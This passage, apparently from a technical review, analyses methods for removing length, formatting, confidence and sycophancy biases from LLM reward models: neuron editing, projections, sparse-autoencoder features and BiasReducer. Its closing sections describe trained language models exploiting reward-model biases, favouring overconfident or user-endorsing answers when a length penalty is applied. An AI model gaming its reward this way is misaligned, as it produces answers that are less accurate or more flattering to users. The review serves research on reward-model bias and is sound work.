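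By this rough calculation, the gain of 4.36 points for Llama 3 with GRM is borderline, and the other three gains could easily be due to chance. All four results are gains, which would happen one time in 16 if each were equally likely to be a rise or a fall. This is mild evidence that CIRM helps, but it is weaker than the one-in-16 figure suggests because the four results share reward models and prompts.

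The calculation covers only variation from the choice of prompts, and training adds more. Huang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 with DPO on FsfairX's labels for the same set of answers. Their length-controlled win rate without correction was 41.82%, four points above Shinoda and colleagues' 37.78%. The regression raised it by 9.55 points, compared with 5.33 in Shinoda and colleagues' experiment. Huang and colleagues used a lower learning rate for Llama 3, so these differences aren't purely random, but they show that details of training can change results by as much as CIRM's largest gain.

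Huang and colleagues also varied the strength of their correction, subtracting 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the estimated length effect. Llama 3's length-controlled win rate rose with each increase, from 41.82% to 42.59%, 46.39%, 48.12%, 50.25% and 51.37%, while its answers steadily shortened from 2,404 characters to 1,867. A steady trend across six training runs is much harder to attribute to chance than a single before-and-after comparison. No comparable series exists for CIRM.

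### Gains without less biased labels

CIRM left FsfairX's labels just as biased towards length, yet the length-controlled win rate rose by 1.71 points for Llama 3 and 2.44 for Gemma 2.

CIRM may have changed which long answers FsfairX preferred without changing how many. If FsfairX stopped choosing padded answers and started choosing detailed ones, the labels would improve even though the share of longer answers stayed the same. Shinoda and colleagues don't report how many labels changed, so we can't tell whether this could explain the gains. Alternatively, the neurons may have affected something unrelated to the five attributes, in which case editing a random set might have worked as well. The gains may also be noise. Training several models on the same unedited labels with different random seeds would show how often a difference of two points arises by chance.

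The GRM results fit the intended explanation better, because CIRM did make GRM's labels less biased. But the same edit to GRM improved Llama 3's length-controlled win rate about ten times as much as Gemma 2's. Llama 3's AlpacaEval answers averaged 2,193 characters with GRM's original labels and 2,201 with CIRM, so any real improvement must have come from something other than shorter answers.

Gemma 2's answers to MT-Bench show how much of the bias reached the language model. They averaged 1,323 characters before DPO. Training on GRM's original labels increased that to 1,538, and CIRM reduced it only to 1,511. But CIRM removed nearly all of the increase in paragraph breaks, which averaged 7.80 before DPO, 8.62 with GRM's original labels and 7.85 with CIRM. With FsfairX's labels, CIRM made almost no difference to either attribute, though training on the original labels had barely increased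 the number of paragraph breaks.

### Leaving out one group of neurons

Shinoda and colleagues tested whether each group of neurons was necessary by repeating the experiment with Llama 3 and FsfairX five times, each time leaving the neurons for one attribute unedited.

| Neurons edited in FsfairX | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.78% | 49.74% | 7.64 |
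| All five groups | 39.49% | 51.19% | 7.62 |
| All except length | 37.10% | 49.83% | 7.81 |
| All except paragraphs | 38.20% | 50.89% | 7.53 |
| All except overlap | 40.02% | 50.24% | 7.54 |
| All except exclamation marks | 37.06% | 50.21% | 7.56 |
| All except bold text | 38.38% | 50.06% | 7.29 |

Leaving out the length neurons eliminated the gain in the length-controlled win rate, and so did leaving out the exclamation-mark neurons, although there are at most 100 of those and up to 1,000 length neurons. The first result appears to support the idea that the length neurons matter, but it's hard to see why exclamation marks would matter so much, especially when CIRM slightly increased FsfairX's preference for them.

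Leaving out one group at a time changed the length-controlled win rate by −2.39, −1.29, +0.53, −2.43 and −1.11 points compared with editing all five groups. These changes sum to −6.69 points, nearly four times the size of the total gain of 1.71. The edits could interact strongly, but random variation of about two points between training runs would produce the same pattern.

Shinoda and colleagues conclude that editing all five groups gives the best balance, because among the six edited versions it ranks first in raw win rate and second on the other two measures. However, the version without the length edit scores highest on MT-Bench, where the unedited model also scores slightly higher than the full edit.

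### Truthfulness

If CIRM makes reward models less sensitive to format, they might become more sensitive to whether an answer is true. Shinoda and colleagues tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With CIRM, Llama 3's score rose from 58.50 to 59.50 using GRM's labels but fell from 59.21 to 58.89 using FsfairX's. Gemma 2's score rose from 62.78 to 63.06 using GRM's labels and from 59.99 to 60.39 using FsfairX's.

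Three rises out of four is weak evidence, because at least three would be rises 31% of the time if each change were equally likely to be a rise or a fall. The sample answers in the paper don't suggest a large improvement either. When asked "Who is Larry Page?", Llama 3 used less formatting after training with CIRM than after training on GRM's original labels. But it also falsely claimed that Page ran Alphabet's "Other Bets" division after stepping down as chief executive. The other two versions of Llama 3 also got his later career wrong.

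### The case for CIRM

Shinoda and colleagues argue that CIRM's main advantages are that it addresses several biases at once and causes fewer trade-offs than correcting for length alone. GRM's results are consistent with this, since its labels were less biased and its accuracy on the Easy split of RM-Bench fell by only half a point.

Huang and colleagues' regression might have done better against CIRM if Shinoda and colleagues had tested the version that corrects for length and Markdown formatting together. They tested only the version for length. Correcting for length doesn't have to make a language model worse at other tasks. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 averaged 60.45% on eight general benchmarks after training on FsfairX's original labels, and 61.94% with the regression.

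Shinoda and colleagues also claim that CIRM lets small reward models match the 70-billion-parameter INF as labellers. Llama 3 trained on labels from GRM with CIRM slightly outperformed Llama 3 trained on INF's labels on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. But some of the small models were already close without CIRM. Llama 3 trained on FsfairX's original labels had a raw win rate of 49.74% and an MT-Bench score of 7.64, compared with 49.61% and 7.42 for INF, although its length-controlled win rate was lower. INF's much higher accuracy on RewardBench, 96.60%, didn't make it a much better labeller, which supports their argument that benchmark accuracy alone is a poor guide.

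The CIRM paper acknowledges that the method may not work when a bias is spread widely through the network or bypasses the selected neurons, and that the language models used as judges may share the biases under study. It also suggests that CIRM can reduce biases it wasn't designed for, but the evidence is a single example, in which Gemma 2 used fewer lists in its answer about Larry Page.

The paper appeared at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, in July 2026. Its entry in the conference archive includes a checklist but no code, so anyone replicating the results would have to rebuild the edit from the description and choose the token positions themselves.

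## When single neurons are the wrong unit: directions and learned features

CIRM left FsfairX's length bias almost unchanged, possibly because no small set of neurons carries it. Transformer blocks read from and write to the running sum through matrices that mix all its coordinates, so a network can store length as a weighted combination of hundreds of neurons and use other combinations of the same neurons for other information. Each neuron then correlates only moderately with length, and a ranking of single neurons can miss a signal that is fully present in the whole vector.

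### Two neurons and one direction

For example, two neurons might each respond to both length and code. L is the response's length in hundreds of words, and F is 1 if the response contains code and −1 if it doesn't.

| Response | L | F | n1 = L + 2F | n2 = L − 2F | n1 + n2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | −1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | −1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

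Each neuron has a rho of only 0.4 with length, but their sum is exactly twice the length, so its rho is 1. A search could easily rank both neurons below thousands of others that have no effect on the reward.

Suppose the reward is Q + 0.15(n1 + n2), where Q is quality. This equals Q + 0.3L, because the code terms cancel. If we fix n1 at its median of 2, the reward becomes

Q + 0.3 + 0.15L − 0.3F.

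The length effect falls by half, but responses with code now lose 0.6 points relative to those without, a bias the original model didn't have. Fixing both neurons removes the length effect but also destroys the difference n1 − n2 = 4F, which later layers may need to recognise code.

We can avoid both problems by subtracting the average of the two neurons from each of them. This leaves 2F and −2F, so their sum no longer depends on length and their difference still indicates code. This operation is called a projection. It removes the part of a vector h that lies along a unit vector p by replacing h with h − (p·h)p.

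### Removing a direction before the reward head

Fein and colleagues applied this idea to five reward models, using the vector that enters the reward head at the last token. To find a direction for length, they had Llama 3.1 8B solve problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and then rewrite correct solutions to be longer, which raised the average from 171 words to 477. The direction p is the average vector for the long solutions minus the average for the short ones, scaled to unit norm. This simple linear probe needs only a label for which solution is longer.

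They then edited the vector for each new response:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p.

With α = 1, this is a full projection. If the reward head is linear with weights w, the new score is

r′ = r − α(w·p)(p·h).

If w·p is zero, the edit does nothing. Otherwise, setting α = 1 makes the average scores of the long and short solutions used to build p exactly equal. The same would happen if p were built from any other attribute, including correctness, so only results on new responses can show that the edit removed a bias.

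The test was whether each model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one of ordinary length. An unbiased model should do this equally often whether the correct solution is short or long.

| Reward model | Short correct, before | Short correct, after | Long correct, before | Long correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
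| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The four newer models penalised long solutions, and the edit reduced the penalty without much effect on short ones. The gap fell from 25.0 points to 6.4 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, but only from 7.5 to 5.5 for Skywork-Llama-8B. DeBERTa, an older model, had preferred long solutions but didn't distinguish correct short ones from incorrect ones, so removing the length signal left it near chance.

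All the long solutions were rewrites and all the short ones were originals, so p may partly reflect the rewriting, the problem Reber and colleagues' second rewrite was meant to solve. Whether the models favored longer or shorter answers also depended on the data. On RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, all five models' scores rose with length before the projection. The projection cut DeBERTa's Spearman correlation with length from 0.61 to 0.07 but raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's from 0.37 to 0.44. Fein and colleagues regard the increase as undoing an overcorrection against long answers. That may be right, but someone who wanted scores to be independent of length on that benchmark would see it as a failure.

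Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%, so the edit did little general damage.

### Overconfidence and agreement with the user

The overconfidence pairs were almost perfectly controlled. One response was "The answer is" followed by the answer, and the other put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front. Adding the hedge to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points across the five models. After projection, the change ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

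That test reused the wording that defined the direction. On RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues took the 257 cases where the edit changed which response a model preferred and had GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty each response expressed. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.29 out of 10, compared with 2.40 for the previously preferred ones, so the direction generalized to other wording.

The strength of the edit (α) mattered more in another experiment, which tested whether reward models favored high stated confidence more when the answer was correct. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, α = 1 raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but α = 1.5 reduced it to 0.01. For Skywork-Llama-8B, α = 0.5 left the correlation unchanged at 0.35, but α = 1, a full projection, lowered it to 0.13. A full projection can therefore remove information needed for scoring.

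The method failed for sycophancy, which in this study meant favoring an answer because the user had suggested it. The models accepted a wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time on questions they otherwise got right. Removing the direction for agreement lowered Skywork-Qwen-8B's rate of accepting wrong suggestions on one benchmark from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also lowered the rate at which the model accepted correction when it was wrong and the user was right, from 57.0% to 16.8%, because a direction, like a neuron, can serve several purposes.

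Fein and colleagues measured how much of each attribute lies along one direction by training a linear classifier, removing its direction, and training another. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. For length, AUC started between 0.84 and 1.00 and fell to between 0.51 and 0.66 in four models. In the smallest Skywork model it was still 0.77, so one direction didn't contain the whole signal. The first classifier reached only 0.49 to 0.77 when distinguishing agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with right ones, so there was no clean direction to remove.

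### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A projection requires us to choose the attribute before looking for its direction. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions from a model's activations without labels. It is a small network with two parts. An encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers f, called features, most of which are zero for any given input. A decoder then tries to rebuild h from f. Training minimises

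‖h − Dec(f)‖² + λ Σ|f|,

where the first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second pushes features towards zero. (Some versions simply keep the largest features and set the rest to zero.) Because only a few features can be active at once, each one often ends up responding to a recognisable kind of text, though nothing guarantees this.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, used such features to reduce a preference for Markdown formatting in six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B. They took autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the original language model, with 131,072 features per layer, and proceeded in four steps:

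1. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in Markdown and produced a plain version of each by deleting the formatting marks.
2. The reward model processed both versions. For each feature, they averaged its activation over all ordinary tokens and subtracted the plain version's average from the Markdown version's.
3. They favored features with a large average difference that varied little between pairs, and kept the top ten across the first ten layers.
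4. When scoring new responses, they set those ten features to zero at every ordinary token and replaced the activations with the decoder's reconstruction.

The search covered 1.3 million features, about as many as the neurons CIRM counted in GRM, but only ten were edited. The search also used ordinary tokens instead of the marker at the end, which made it possible to find a layer 3 feature that activates on the double asterisks around bold text.

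Most of the 100 highest-ranked features were in layers 1 to 3. CIRM's candidates were also mostly in early layers, but Sun and colleagues searched only the first ten of 32 layers because the autoencoders reconstructed later ones poorly.

On RM-Bench, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the Hard split, where style favors the worse response, but fell by 5.1 points on Easy and 1.0 on Normal. The average gap between Easy and Hard shrank by about 30%, from 41.9 points to 29.5.

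The choice of features was less stable than this suggests. With 100 pairs instead of 500, six of the ten features stayed the same for one Skywork model, but the gain on Hard fell from 9.2 points to 1.4. Features chosen on that model also reduced the bias in five others, though sometimes with a larger loss of Normal accuracy. In the Tulu reward model, Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but Normal accuracy fell from 73.8% to 63.4%.

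Sun and colleagues argue that sparse features are necessary, because a simpler edit reduced average accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%. That edit subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain activations from every response, at each layer. It is a poor test of directions in general, because it subtracted the same vector even from plain responses, while a projection subtracts more from responses that have more of the attribute. Just before a linear reward head, subtracting a fixed vector would lower every score equally and leave the ranking unchanged. In earlier layers, it can push plain responses far from their normal activations.

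The main results don't include a control with reconstructed activations and all features intact, so we can't tell how much of the gains came from setting the ten features to zero. Replacing activations with their reconstruction changes the scores on its own, by an average of 0.65 to 1.14 points in each of the first ten layers.

### Training a coordinate to represent length

An autoencoder trained without labels may have no feature for length, or may spread it across many. *BiasReducer* addresses this by reserving one coordinate for each of several attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, and training it to track that attribute.

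The encoder's input is the difference between the final vectors of a preferred and a rejected response. Three additional training terms determine what the reserved coordinates represent. One makes the length coordinate follow the difference in word count between natural responses. Another uses rewrites to make the coordinate rise when a response gets longer and fall when it gets shorter. The last assigns changes common to all kinds of rewrites to a separate part of the encoder, so that the rewriter's habits don't count as length.

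The next step finds a direction C, the covariance between the final vector h and the length coordinate z across the training responses. The reward head's weights w then become

w′ = w − λ (w·C / C·C) C.

Algebraically, this is the same edit as the projection before the reward head, with C in place of p and λ in place of α. The methods differ in how they find the direction and choose the strength. Setting λ = 1 gives the edited score zero covariance with z in the training data but, like regression, would also remove legitimate links between length and quality. To limit this, *BiasReducer* chooses the λ that changes scores most while keeping the drop in accuracy on held-out preferences below a fixed limit.

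For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly each coordinate varies with the reward and by how much each edit would change the scores. The ranking requires responses and scores but no preference labels. One version applies only the top-ranked edit, and another combines several.

Across five reward models, the combined version raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's Hard split, from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. The first two tests favor methods that overcorrect, because they use pairs in which the worse response has the style that biased models prefer. Results on the Easy split would show how much the edit reduces accuracy when the more elaborate response is better.

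Some evidence from training suggests that the edits don't just shorten answers at the expense of quality. Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 274 words before reinforcement learning, 331 after training with an unedited Mistral reward model, and 285 after training with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality at 4.24, 4.29 and 4.53 out of 10, respectively.

Another experiment replaced the trained coordinates with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and matched each attribute to the feature that correlated with it most. The average correlation on held-out data was 0.26, compared with 0.55 for the trained coordinates, and the resulting edits improved accuracy less on all three benchmarks. Picking the most correlated feature from an existing set, as a neuron search does, was therefore worse than training a coordinate for the purpose, although the experiment didn't include ordinary neurons.

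The second experiment removed the decoder's direction for each attribute instead of C. With one edit per dataset, average gains on the three benchmarks fell from 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points to about half a point each. A coordinate can therefore detect an attribute well even if its decoder direction has little influence on the score. Removing C has a larger effect, but C includes everything in the final vector that varies with the coordinate, so it may be less specific to the attribute.

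### How the methods compare with neuron ranking

| | CIRM | Fein and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | *BiasReducer* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What it edits** | Hundreds to thousands of neurons | One direction for length or hedging | Ten features in early layers | Reward-head weights, along one or more directions |
| **Data** | 500 instances with computed attributes | Hundreds of contrasting responses | 500 controlled pairs | About 80,000 preference pairs, plus rewrites |
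| **Training** | None | None, only averages | None if an autoencoder exists | One encoder and decoder per reward model |
| **How to interpret the unit** | Inspect each neuron | Look at the responses that define it | Read text that activates each feature | Check that it follows the intended attribute |

The projection takes the least compute to run, since with a linear reward head we can build it into the weights once. The sparse autoencoder takes the most. For one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the encoder and decoder together have about 1.1 billion weights, so editing four layers adds more than half as many weights as the reward model has.

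Sparse features are probably the easiest to inspect, but automatic descriptions of them can be misleading. A language model described the layer-3 feature for double asterisks as "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts", but the examples that activated it most strongly showed that it responded to the asterisks.

The causal effect of a direction in the reward head's input is also easier to establish. Nothing comes after the reward head, so we can calculate exactly how the direction affects the score, and no later layer can compensate for an edit there. We still need to find out whether the direction represents length or something that accompanies it. For neurons and features in early layers, we also need to find out whether the score depends on them. The main comparisons in the three newer papers don't include random directions or random features, and CIRM also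 lacks this kind of control.

None of these papers compares neuron ranking with a direction or a learned feature on the same reward model. Fein and colleagues compared their projection with Huang and colleagues' regression on the same five models. Each model chose the best of 64 answers to a prompt, and they measured the correlation between score and length among those 64. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of this correlation was 0.10 with neither method, 0.04 with the projection and 0.12 with the regression. On GSM8K, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8% with the projection and fell to 61.2% with the regression. All of the projection's gain came from DeBERTa.

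Shinoda and colleagues also compared CIRM with the regression, but on other models and tasks, so the regression can't be used as a common baseline. *BiasReducer* was compared with two fine-tuning methods. Sun and colleagues ran the test closest to CIRM's experiments, on a two-billion-parameter GRM model also based on Gemma 2. The gap between the Easy and Hard splits narrowed by 10.0 points in their test, compared with 2.4 for CIRM. But the unedited models scored differently on the Hard split (39.1% and 45.7%), so the two studies used either different versions of GRM or different test settings.

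A fair comparison would use one reward model and one set of controlled pairs and adjust each method until it removed the same share of the length gap. The better unit would be the one that preserved more of the gap between correct and incorrect answers.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

Even a perfect edit for length may not improve the language model we train with the edited reward model. Lamparth and colleagues used Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model to train Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward and ran each setting with four random seeds.

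| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence for correct answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Without the penalty, stated confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the level of the original language model, so the penalty caused the decline. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which reducing one bias makes training exploit another. They think it happens because leaving out hedges saves tokens and reward models already favor confident answers. The accuracy loss could have a simpler cause, such as short answers leaving less room to work out the facts. The experiment applied a penalty to the score, so editing the inside of the reward model could have a different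 effect.

A simplified example shows how substitution can happen even if the edit removes only length. Suppose the reward is 0.3L + 0.2C, where L is length and C is confidence. Both are normally distributed in the starting model's answers, with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of c. Under the usual RLHF objective with β = 1, optimal training raises average confidence by 0.2 + 0.3c. If we remove length from the reward, training raises it by 0.2.

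| Correlation c in the starting model's answers | Rise in confidence, original reward | Rise in confidence, length removed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

If longer answers tend to be less confident, rewarding length also lowers confidence, so removing that reward makes confidence rise four times as much. If longer answers tend to be more confident, the same edit makes confidence rise less. The reward model and the edit are the same in both rows, so a benchmark with fixed responses would give the same result for both.

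Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. They construct four starting models for which the same edit gives identical benchmark results. After training, however, the edit leads to success, success with a side effect, substitution or overcorrection, depending on the model. They also review 30 published works on reducing such biases and find that none reports enough evidence to rule out substitution.

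This affects which attributes to choose at the start of a neuron search. CIRM's five attributes are all surface properties of the text, and none measures confidence or agreement with the user. Adding those two requires new labels, but we can reuse the stored activations. We should also measure how the attributes correlate in answers from the language model we plan to train, because the correlations may have a different sign in a benchmark.

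Agreement with the user is worth including even when length is the target. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behavior were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage endorsement, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

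Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the edited reward model for best-of-N selection or a short training run with at least two different starting models, and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the answers. These measurements can detect substitution only among those four attributes, so some of the answers are also worth reading for changes nobody thought to measure.
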